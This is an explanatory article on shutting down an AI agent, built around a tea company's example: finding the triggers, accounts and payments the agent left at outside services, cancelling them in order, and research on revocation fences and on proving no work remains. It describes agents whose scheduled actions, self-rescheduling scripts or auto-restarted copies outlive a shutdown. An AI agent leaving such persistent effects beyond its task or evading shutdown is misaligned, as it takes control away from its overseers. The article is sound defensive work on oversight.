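| Identifier at the holder | Workflow 4821 |
| Owner account | An account the agent opened with its own email address |
| Permission used | An OAuth grant over the company's mailbox |
| Condition | Every Monday at eight |
| Action | Emails an order for boxes to the packaging supplier |
| Expiry | None |
| Task that created it | Keeping packaging orders going when the server fails |
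| Method of cancellation | Sign in and delete the workflow, then revoke the mailbox grant |
| Survives a stop? | No, the office manager will order boxes by hand |

The task is useful if the agent was working from a mistake. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every action an agent takes in the outside world to the stored information that justified it. If the tea company learned that its agent had the wrong refund policy, it could use these links to find every trigger based on that policy.

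Triggers that should survive need extra work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a procedure for withdrawing an agent's authority from all the work it has started. Deleting all of that work would stop too much, because some of it may also rest on somebody else's authority. But an item that the deployer leaves alone continues on the authority that the deployer meant to withdraw. The procedure moves such an item to a permission that doesn't depend on the withdrawn authority, without changing what the item does. If the tea company wants to keep its sales reports, the inventory could name a new grant from the owner to replace the agent's.

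A deployer can build the inventory by logging triggers as the agent creates them, by asking the services that hold them, or by looking for traces that the triggers leave elsewhere.

### Logging triggers as the agent creates them

An agent's requests to outside services usually pass through conventional software, which can log each request and its reply. The log must include the replies because they often contain the trigger's identifier. It must also be on a different machine from the agent, or the owner may erase it along with everything else on the agent's machine.

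For AI test environments, Lu recommends similar records that the agents cannot change. These would cover the work each agent starts or delegates, its scheduled tasks and the permissions behind them. Lu warns that if the records are incomplete, a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks.

A log of every request is tedious to search, since an agent may make thousands of routine requests for each trigger it creates. The deployer can instead use a broker, a separate program that registers triggers on the agent's behalf:

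1. The agent sends the broker the details of the trigger and the task it is for. The agent has no credentials of its own for the holder.
2. The broker adds an entry to the inventory and marks it "pending".
3. The broker sends the registration to the holder.
4. The holder replies with an identifier. The broker adds this to the entry and marks it "active".

The order protects against failures. If the broker crashes after sending the registration, the pending entry warns the deployer that a trigger may exist.

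A broker can also record who was responsible for a request. According to South, services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. South describes gateways that record both the agent and the person who authorised it, as named in the agent's credential. Such a gateway can then exchange that credential for the simple API key that an older service expects.

A broker can also reduce duplicates. Ding and colleagues describe research on agents restored from a saved state. The restored agent may word its requests slightly differently, so an outside service treats them as new and acts twice. A restored purchasing agent could create a second Monday reorder this way. A broker could find the existing entry and return it instead.

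Logs and brokers miss triggers that the agent created before the deployer installed the log or broker, as well as triggers that the agent creates in a browser. They also miss triggers created by other triggers, such as one that a Google script creates to schedule its own next run.

### Asking the holders

Many services that hold triggers let customers list them, but the results may depend on who asks. Microsoft describes four such cases for Graph subscriptions. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for organization webhooks* sets different rules for people and for OAuth apps. Microsoft's *Automation* describes a single page for everything stored on one Azure SRE Agent, an agent that monitors and maintains cloud systems.

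| Service | Who asks | What the list contains |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph | An app acting for a signed-in user | The app's own subscriptions for that user |
| Microsoft Graph | An app acting for itself | The app's own subscriptions for itself and for any user in the organisation |
| Microsoft Graph | A user, through an app with the permission Subscription.Read.All | Every app's subscriptions for that user |
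| Microsoft Graph | A Global Administrator, through an app with the same permission | Every app's subscriptions for every user |
| GitHub organisation | An owner, or someone with permission to manage webhooks | The organisation's webhooks, except those that OAuth apps created |
| GitHub organisation | An OAuth app with the necessary access | Only the webhooks it created |
| Google Apps Script | A user working in one script | That user's triggers in that script |
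| Azure SRE Agent | A user of the Automation page | Every scheduled task and web-request trigger on that agent |

Only a signed-in administrator can get the full Graph list, because Subscription.Read.All works only on behalf of a user. A program that runs unattended under its own permissions can list only its own subscriptions. Microsoft's table of permissions also omits Subscription.Read.All for some kinds of data, such as call recordings and staff shifts, so an administrator should create a test subscription of each kind that matters and check that it appears in the list.

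An owner who lists a GitHub organisation's webhooks with a personal token won't see any that the agent created through an OAuth app. The app could list them, but only while somebody still has its credentials. GitHub also returns just 30 webhooks at a time unless the request specifies more, so a hastily written script might read only the first page.

Google Calendar may offer no way to list notification channels, since Google describes requests only for creating and stopping them. The messages that arrive on a channel can partly make up for this, since each one identifies the calendar and, if the channel expires, gives the expiry time. An app can also attach a short text to the channel, which Google repeats in every message. Google's example includes "createdBy=mobile". A deployer could have the agent write its name and task there, so that anyone who saw a message would know which agent created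 the channel and for what task.

These restrictions matter less if one broker registers everything. At Graph and GitHub, the broker could list all of its registrations because it is the app that created them. At Google Calendar, it could create channels with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Any user of the same app could then stop those channels.

The inventory also needs entries for services that the deployer cannot check. Zhu and Wang require the deployer to list every service that the agent's work could reach, and to mark a service "indeterminate" if it offers no way to list leftover work or block it. They prove that no outside check can resolve this uncertainty. Such a service looks the same to the deployer whether it holds nothing or a delayed job, so any check that clears it in the first case will wrongly clear it in the second.

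If triggers expire by a known date, their owner can confirm they are gone without a list of them. The tea company could mark Google Calendar "indeterminate" on the day of the shutdown and clear the entry once every channel must have expired, provided nothing is still creating new ones.

### Following traces

Asking holders works only for services the deployer already knows about. To find the rest, it can look for what triggers leave behind elsewhere:

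- Saved passwords and API keys name the services they open.
- Connected-apps pages list the outside services that have OAuth grants.
- Welcome messages and receipts point to accounts that the agent opened.
- Bank, card and digital wallet records show payments, much as they do for an executor.

A trace usually identifies only the service that holds a trigger. For example, a connected-apps page shows that an automation service has access, but somebody still has to sign in to that service and read the workflows.

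Triggers inside a service the company uses every day may leave no separate trace. The forwarding rule needed no new account, password or payment, and the email provider may not have sent a message about it.

### How many of the ten each method finds

The result of the tea company's search depends on how the agent set up each item. Suppose it created the mail subscription, the webhook, the forwarding rule, the automation workflow and the currency order through logged tools, and the other five items in a browser. It opened its own accounts at the automation service and the shipping seller, and put the assistant task in the office manager's account. It registered the blockchain job from a new wallet, but the payments come from the company's wallet. The company searches on the day of the shutdown, before anyone deletes the agent's mailbox.

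Connected-apps pages count as traces here because they list permissions, not stored instructions.

| Item | Who can list it | Does it expire? | What finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-change subscription | The agent's app, or an administrator with the extra permission | Within seven days | Log, holder's list |
| Payment-event webhook | Staff with access to the card processor's settings | No | Log, holder's list |
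| Mailbox forwarding rule | The mailbox's user or an administrator | No | Log, holder's list |
| Automation workflow | Anyone who can sign in to the agent's account there | No | Log, traces |
| Assistant task | The office manager | No | Holder's list, traces |
| App permission | The online shop's administrators | Probably not while the app uses it every night | Traces |
| Trial account | Anyone who can sign in to it | The trial ends on day 14, but the paid plan renews | Traces |
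| Recurring payment | Staff with access to the bank account | No | Holder's list, traces |
| Open limit order | Anyone who can sign in to the broker | After a few months at many brokers | Log, holder's list |
| Blockchain job | Anyone who knows its administrator's address | It stops when its balance runs low, but anyone can top it up | Traces |

Of the ten items, five appear in the log, six in the holders' lists and six in the traces. The log and the holders' lists together cover only seven, because four items appear in both. The traces combined with either of the other sources cover all ten.

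The real company did worse because it kept no log and its owner deleted the agent's mailbox. It would find nine items using the holders' lists and the remaining traces. It would discover the trial account from the card statement after day 14.

A company doing this search would not know that the total was ten. Biologists face the same difficulty with animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, later catch a second group, and count how many already have marks. If the two searches find *a* and *b* items, with *m* in common, the estimated total is:

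a × b ÷ m

The formula assumes that finding an item in one search makes it no more or less likely to turn up in the other. For the tea company's triggers, this assumption fails badly:

| Searches compared | Calculation | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Log and holders' lists | 5 × 6 ÷ 4 | 7.5 |
| Holders' lists and traces | 6 × 6 ÷ 2 | 18 |
| Log and traces | 5 × 6 ÷ 1 | 30 |

The log and the holders' lists tend to contain the same items, namely those the agent created through an API at a service the company already used, so the estimate from those two sources is too low. A close match between a deployer's log and what its usual services report is reassuring about those services but is little evidence about others.

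### Removing an agent's identity

The search would be easier if every service used the same identity for the agent. South describes an experimental extension to SCIM, the account-management standard, that would give each agent its own record with named owners. To retire an agent, the company would delete its record. The company's sign-in system would then notify the connected services, which would remove the agent from their access lists. Somebody would transfer or shut down whatever the agent still owned.

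South distinguishes deleting the agent's identity from revoking its credentials, after which a service may still have the agent registered and trust it. But deletion would reach only the services connected to the company's sign-in system, and only what the agent did there under its own name. It would not reveal the assistant task in the office manager's account or the shipping trial that the agent opened with a password. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta are also developing their own identity systems for agents, and South reports that these work together only to a limited extent.

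Researchers have paid little attention to undoing what agents leave behind. Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, while 88 deal with auditing, 66 deal with forgetting and 27 offer a rollback mechanism. None reports how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback and deletion, so they probably did not miss much of it, though they describe their counts as estimates, not a census. The share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. For now, a deployer should still assume that the agent's software cannot undo its own registrations, and should write cancellation steps for each one that a person can follow.

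### Browsers, outdated entries and theft

An agent that uses a browser can unintentionally bypass the log, as happened with five of the tea company's ten items. The holder's records may not help either, since South considers it nearly impossible for a service to distinguish such an agent's actions from the user's. The deployer could save the address of every page on which the agent submits a form. Most of those forms would be searches, but the addresses would show which services to check. If the agent also has to use one mailbox and one payment card for every sign-up, its accounts are more likely to leave traces where somebody will look.

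An accurate inventory soon goes out of date. Watching one Google calendar for a year, for example, takes at least 52 week-long channels, each with a new identifier. Employees also edit workflows, replace cards and change jobs.

The deployer can correct for this by regularly comparing the inventory with the holders' lists and recording the date of each check. If a trigger is in the inventory but not on the holder's list, it has probably expired or been deleted. A trigger that appears only on the holder's list is more useful to find, because it shows that the agent, or someone using its access, created it without logging it. While the agent is still running, the deployer can ask it why.

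A full inventory would also be useful to a thief, since it shows which services can spend the company's money or read its mail. The entries should therefore record where each credential is stored, but not the credential itself. Similarly, Microsoft's list of subscriptions omits the secret string that an app chose for each one, and GitHub's list of webhooks replaces their secrets with asterisks.

A broker is a more attractive target than the list because, like a credential vault, it has working credentials for every holder.

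The deployer also has to protect the inventory from the agent, which should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. However, Ding and colleagues point out that if nobody can alter a record, it may be impossible to honor a request to delete personal data. The entry for the assistant task should therefore say "replies to waiting customers" and leave out their names.

For a company with one agent, a broker is probably not worth the trouble. The tea company could give the agent a form that adds rows to a spreadsheet. The office manager could then spend an hour each month comparing the rows with the holders' lists, the connected-apps pages and the card statement. A deployer with hundreds of agents could not keep up by hand and would need the broker and staff to protect it.

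## Cancelling the triggers and showing that none remain

With an inventory, the tea company knows what to cancel. The order still matters, because cancelling one trigger can set off another or lock the company out of the account it needs next.

### A cancellation order

Suppose the company gets a second chance at the shutdown. It is day 8 of the shipping trial, the server is still on, nobody has deleted the agent's mailbox or passwords, and the inventory lists all ten items. The company could work in this order:

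1. Stop the agent from registering new triggers.
2. Disable any trigger set to fire when the agent falls silent, then stop the agent.
3. Delete the other triggers at the services that hold them.
4. Revoke the permissions that the agent and its triggers used.
5. Wait until every expiry, retry window and scheduled run has passed.
6. Check each service again, and only then delete the agent's mailbox, logs and passwords.

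If the agent can still register triggers, the list may grow while someone is cancelling them. A broker can refuse new registrations, and a company without a broker can take away the agent's browser and outside tools. Some triggers, such as a script that schedules its own next run, create or revive others, so the company should delete them before the triggers they create.

The agent's program should keep running until the second step is complete, because stopping it may set off a trigger. For example, a monitoring service might start a copy of the agent on another machine if the server stops responding for five minutes. The countdown timers at exchanges also run out when the agent's signals stop, and may cancel an order that was protecting an investment. If nobody can sign in to the service that holds such a trigger, a small program can send the agent's regular signal until somebody gets access.

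Lu adds that if a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. At the tea company, an employee should start reading the support mailbox before the shutdown. In an emergency, however, Lu advises shutting the agent down first and then checking what is still running.

The agent's records should be removed last. *Decommission*, part of an Australian government standard for AI systems, requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes and to remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources unique to it. If an agency removed the logs first, it might lose the identifiers it needs to cancel the agent's triggers.

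### Whether to revoke or delete first

Revoking permissions before deleting triggers stops harm sooner. Removing one grant on the email provider's connected-apps page blocks every workflow that uses it, including any the company has not found. Deleting triggers takes longer because somebody has to sign in to each service and read what is there.

But if a trigger depends on the same credential that is used to manage it, revoking that credential also removes the access needed to delete the trigger. The packaging reorder uses a grant over the company's mailbox, but the company manages the reorder by signing in to the automation service, so it can safely revoke the grant first. The agent's app, however, uses the same credentials to read the mailbox and to delete its mail-change subscription. If the company revokes those credentials first, it may have to wait up to seven days for the subscription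 to expire.

The risk is greater for triggers that don't expire. For example, a GitHub organisation owner's list of webhooks omits those belonging to an OAuth app. If the owner revokes the app's access before deleting its webhooks, the webhooks may remain where nobody can see them.

Some companies may make this choice without noticing. In the procedure South describes for businesses, deleting an agent's identity from the central sign-in system also invalidates its credentials. An administrator would then need another way into each service to remove what the agent had stored there.

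A deployer can often avoid having to choose between deleting triggers first and revoking access first by saving each service's list of triggers, with their identifiers, before revoking anything. It also helps to have an administrator's account that does not depend on the agent's permissions. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much harm could occur while the triggers are being deleted. If deletion takes two hours and the only trigger due in that time is an order for boxes, deleting first carries little risk. If an intruder is reading customers' mail through the agent's grant, two hours is too long, and revoking first is better even if it leaves a few subscriptions behind.

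### The order applied to the ten items

Once the agent has stopped, the company should start by cancelling the triggers that could do the most damage soonest. The currency order comes first because it could spend £111,000 in an afternoon.

| Item | What the company does | What it then waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Open limit order | Cancels it at the broker | Confirmation, including whether part of it executed |
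| Blockchain job | Withdraws the allowance, then cancels the job with the agent's key | A Monday without a payment |
| Assistant task | Deletes it from the office manager's account | The end of any run in progress |
| Automation workflow | Deletes it, then revokes its mailbox grant | A Monday without an order |
| Trial account | Turns off renewal with the agent's password | Day 14 without a charge |
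| Payment-event webhook | Deletes it in the card processor's settings | The end of any retries, up to three days at Stripe |
| Mail-change subscription | Deletes it through the agent's app, then revokes the app's access | Its expiry, if the deletion fails |
| App permission | Revokes it at the shop platform | A night without copying in the platform's log |
| Mailbox forwarding rule | Keeps it and makes an employee responsible for it | Nothing |
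| Recurring payment | Keeps it and makes an employee responsible for it | Nothing |

The blockchain job is an exception to deleting first. The company can stop the payments immediately by withdrawing the allowance, because this doesn't affect the key that cancels the job.

The longest wait is for the mail-change subscription. If the deletion fails, Microsoft Graph could send a notice just before the subscription expires and then retry it for four hours. If nothing has renewed the subscription, the last notice could arrive seven days and four hours (172 hours) after the shutdown. If the company does its final check nine days after the shutdown, the next Monday and day 14 of the trial will also have passed.

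One Monday without an order is weak evidence that the scheduled reorder is gone, because the workflow may have failed for another reason. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in its tests of whether agents obey a revocation. Agents using the models Qwen and Gemma often reached their execution limits before publishing anything, even in control runs, so the absence of a publication did not show that an agent had recognised the revocation. The tea company should check the automation account as well as waiting for Monday.

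### Why a receipt is not proof

A service that acknowledges a cancellation may be confirming only that it received the request. Liu and colleagues, whose test gateways kept accepting a revoked permission, also compared rules for deciding that a revocation is complete, using eight cases. A rule that relied on a stored revocation notice wrongly declared seven of them complete, and one that relied on the gateways' confirmations was wrong in five. A rule that also checked for forbidden actions produced no false results.

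The software that runs an agent can also continue work that has been cancelled. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six ready-made software frameworks for building agents. Khan started a tool, cancelled it or let its deadline pass, and recorded whether its action still took place after the framework had reported the stop. The tests used no language model, so the results concern only the conventional software around it.

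In all six frameworks, some actions took place after a reported cancellation. In five, this happened with tools running on a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program and was not interrupted by the cancellation. In the sixth, LangGraph.js, it happened even without a separate thread.

Timeouts gave more varied results. Actions took place after the deadline in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had taken place. LlamaIndex Workflows had no late actions. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow a timeout on a synchronous tool because it could not interrupt the tool safely.

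Khan also tested Temporal, which keeps long-running jobs going through crashes. A job that regularly reported back received the cancellation and took no action, but an otherwise identical job that did not report back acted after it was cancelled. Temporal documents this behaviour, so developers can plan for it, but someone who only clicks "cancel" may not know which kind of job is running.

If a framework fails to stop a tool, a deployer can switch off its own machine, but it cannot switch off a service that holds a trigger. Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. The program blocked the late actions in all six frameworks, though it cannot block an action that bypasses it.

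Such a check is called a fence. It rejects anything that relies on withdrawn authority, and it must run where the action takes effect. An agent may find its permission valid a moment before somebody revokes it, so *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* concludes that the service must check again when it carries out the action.

### Three different states after a revocation

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, distinguishes three states that a deployer might mean by "stopped":

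- No new use: nobody can use the withdrawn permission to authorise more work.
- No unwanted effect: work that the permission has already authorised can no longer do anything the deployer would reject.
- Quiescence: no work that rests on the permission can still take effect at all.

If the tea company revokes the workflow's mailbox grant while the email provider still has a scheduled order to send, there is no new use, but the boxes may still arrive. If the only work left is an invoice on its way to the bookkeeper, and the company is happy for it to arrive, there is no unwanted effect, although the system is not yet quiescent. For most shutdowns, it is enough to have both no new use and no unwanted effect.

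Santos-Grueiro tested permission deletion on Kafka, which stores streams of messages and passes them between programs. Kafka runs on several servers, called brokers, and each checks permissions separately. In all ten trials, after Kafka reported that it had deleted a permission, a broker that had not yet applied the change still accepted a message that the deletion should have blocked.

Waiting for every broker to apply the deletion prevented new use, but a request that had already passed the check could still add its message. When Santos-Grueiro paused a request after the check and released it once every broker had applied the deletion, Kafka stored the message.

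The remedy was a fence that works as follows:

1. When Kafka authorises a request, the fence records which version of the permission it used.
2. The fence keeps that record open until Kafka has stored the message.
3. After a revocation, the fence rejects new requests under the old version.
4. It reports success only when every broker has applied the deletion and no request under the old version is still open.

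With the fence, none of the ten trials produced a forbidden message, and all ten authorised requests finished. Versions that only blocked new requests or only waited for old ones failed in every run. The full fence cut the number of messages Kafka could handle by 15% to 19%. Santos-Grueiro tested it on one kind of write with a fixed set of brokers, so other uses of Kafka may need further protection.

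In NATS, another messaging system, the counters showed no messages stored or pending after Santos-Grueiro deleted the stored messages. But they did not cover one message that NATS had already handed to an application. When Santos-Grueiro let the application continue, it published its result in all 30 trials. Waiting for the application to finish before reporting success prevented this. The tea company could make the same mistake by reading an empty list of workflows as proof that no run is in progress.

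### Zhu and Wang's cut and fences

An agent's authority usually extends over many services, so the procedure Zhu and Wang propose for withdrawing it puts a fence at each one. The goal is quiescence for one source of authority, such as the owner's permission for the agent to buy packaging.

Each source of authority has a version number. The procedure starts with a cut, in which a central record replaces the current version, e, with e + 1. The same step freezes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent between them under version e. After the cut, nobody can issue or extend a permission under version e, but work it has already authorised can continue.

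When each service learns of the cut, it installs its own fence by placing a marker in its log, and it rejects every later request that relies on version e. It must also produce a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted before the marker. Suppose the company makes the cut at 10:00 and the email provider installs its fence at 10:02. An order that the provider accepted at 10:01 goes ahead, with a receipt for that exact order, but the provider rejects one that arrives at 10:03. The services' clocks do not have to agree, because each service compares requests only with the marker in its own log.

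### Messages in transit

Fences and empty lists can still miss a message in transit between two services. Suppose the automation service has just sent the packaging order and correctly reports that it has no work left. The email provider also correctly reports that it has no work left, because the order has not reached it yet.

Zhu and Wang therefore give every message between services a unique identifier. Each message must have exactly one recorded ending: the receiving service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. The procedure then checks that:

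messages sent = messages on the list fixed at the cut = messages with a recorded ending

The equals signs mean that all three lists contain the same identifiers, once each. Comparing totals would not be enough. If the services sent messages 101, 102 and 103 but recorded endings for 101, 102 and 102, both totals would be three even though message 103 could still cause an order. An accepted message also needs follow-up until the work it starts at the receiving service has ended.

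### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

The procedure ends with one of three verdicts:

- "Not quiescent" means there is evidence of something still active, such as an open task or a message with no recorded ending.
- "Indeterminate" means there is no known active work, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.
- "Quiescent" means every listed service has a fence, and all the work and messages that rested on the old version are accounted for.

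Confirmed active work determines the verdict even when other evidence is missing. If the broker confirms that the currency order is open and the bank does not reply, the verdict is "not quiescent". A service's failure to reply is never evidence that cancellation succeeded, however long the deployer waits. An expiry counts as evidence if the service reliably enforces it and it covers any work derived from the expired permission.

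Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases, all with the expected outcome. In several cases, a separate program had already scheduled an action when the researchers intervened. The program acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the researchers did | Result of the late action |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task only | Accepted in both cases |
| Made a cut without a fence | Accepted in the one case |
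| Made a cut and installed a fence | Rejected in both cases |
| Made a cut and installed a fence, then restarted the system | Rejected in the one case |
| Made a cut and installed a fence while another process held outdated data | Rejected in the one case |

The numbers are small, but the program's action and timing were the same in the first three rows, so the fence explains the difference.

The researchers also wrote a separate checker to examine each test's records, and its results matched all 17 outcomes. They then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut, and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering. The checker rejected all 44 altered records by computing what should have happened.

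### What the proof assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that the procedure cannot wrongly return "quiescent" if nine assumptions hold. The hardest assumption to meet is probably that the list of services is complete. If the tea company built its list only from the agent's log and the holders' own lists, it would include six of the nine services and omit the shop platform, the shipping seller and the blockchain network. All six could pass every check while the blockchain job kept paying the grower each Monday.

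The procedure also needs the services to cooperate. Each must install a fence, identify all the work that depends on the old authority and sign a statement of the result. The services described so far offer lists, delete buttons and status codes, which fall well short of this. For most of the tea company's services, the verdict on the day of the shutdown would therefore be "indeterminate".

Santos-Grueiro's analysis also depends on evidence from the service. In an audit of eight operations, the analysis produced a verdict on only one because the evidence for the other seven was incomplete. The audit was meant to check that missing evidence stops the analysis, so it does not estimate how common the problem is.

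Zhu and Wang's tests involved no outside services or network requests. The actions were harmless records in a local file. The tests are good evidence that the software follows the procedure, but they cannot show whether a bank or an email provider could install a suitable fence. The verdict also doesn't cover reversing earlier actions, so a packaging order sent before the fence was in place would still need a separate cancellation.

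### Keeping work that has another valid authority

Suppose the tea company also uses a translation agent, which takes work from both the purchasing agent and the office manager. Retiring the purchasing agent should not stop the translation agent, because the office manager still uses it. But if the purchasing agent had also authorised an outside agent that nobody else uses, that agent should stop, even though it belongs to another company.

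Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for finding which agents lose their authority. They draw each permission as an arrow from the party that gives it to the agent that receives it. If G is the whole diagram and e is the arrow to remove, the agents to stop are:

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here, reach means every agent reachable by following arrows from a trusted starting point, and the minus sign excludes the agents that can still be reached after the permission is removed. In records from 500 test runs, this rule preserved the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another valid authority. A simpler rule that revoked everything downstream of the removed permission would have stopped those agents.

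If the company withdraws several permissions at once, it must remove them all before applying the rule. Suppose the office manager leaves on the day the purchasing agent retires. If the company checked each withdrawal separately, the translator would still have authority from whichever of the two remained, so neither check would stop it. Removing both arrows together shows that the translator has no authority left.

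The rule assumes that any one authority is enough. Zhu and Wang also allow for work that needs several. When the agent's authority ends, a sales report that either the agent or the owner can authorise can continue under the owner's authority, but a payment that needs both must stop. In one of their tests, the software correctly rejected an action that needed two authorities but had only one.

When work will continue under another authority, the software must transfer it in a single step and record the change. For the tea company's forwarding rule, the office manager would have to approve the forwarding and be able to stop it. Just renaming the rule "Office manager's rule" would not be enough.

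### Checking the evidence separately

*From Revocation to Closure*, a 2026 technical note by Moon Lee, focuses on checking the evidence of a shutdown. As Zhu and Wang describe it, Lee's approach, Bounded Agent Closure, groups the evidence under authority, execution, commitments and operational state. A verifier then compares the evidence with requirements declared in advance.

Lee's verifier does not make a cut or install fences. Zhu and Wang regard the two approaches as complementary, since their procedure produces evidence that a verifier like Lee's could check. Lee's approach seems easier for a small company to imitate, because the company can start with whatever evidence its services provide. But if the company accepts weak evidence, such as a screenshot of an empty list, it could pass its own check while a trigger is still active.

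The tea company could write its requirements before the shutdown and have someone other than the person cancelling the triggers check that they were met. For authority, it might require a connected-apps page that no longer lists the agent's grants. For execution, it might require a workflow history with no runs after the deletion, and for commitments, the broker's confirmation that the currency order had closed. For operational state, it could check that no copy of the agent was still running. If the automation service erased the history along with the workflow, the company would mark execution "indeterminate" and ask the packaging supplier whether another order had arrived.
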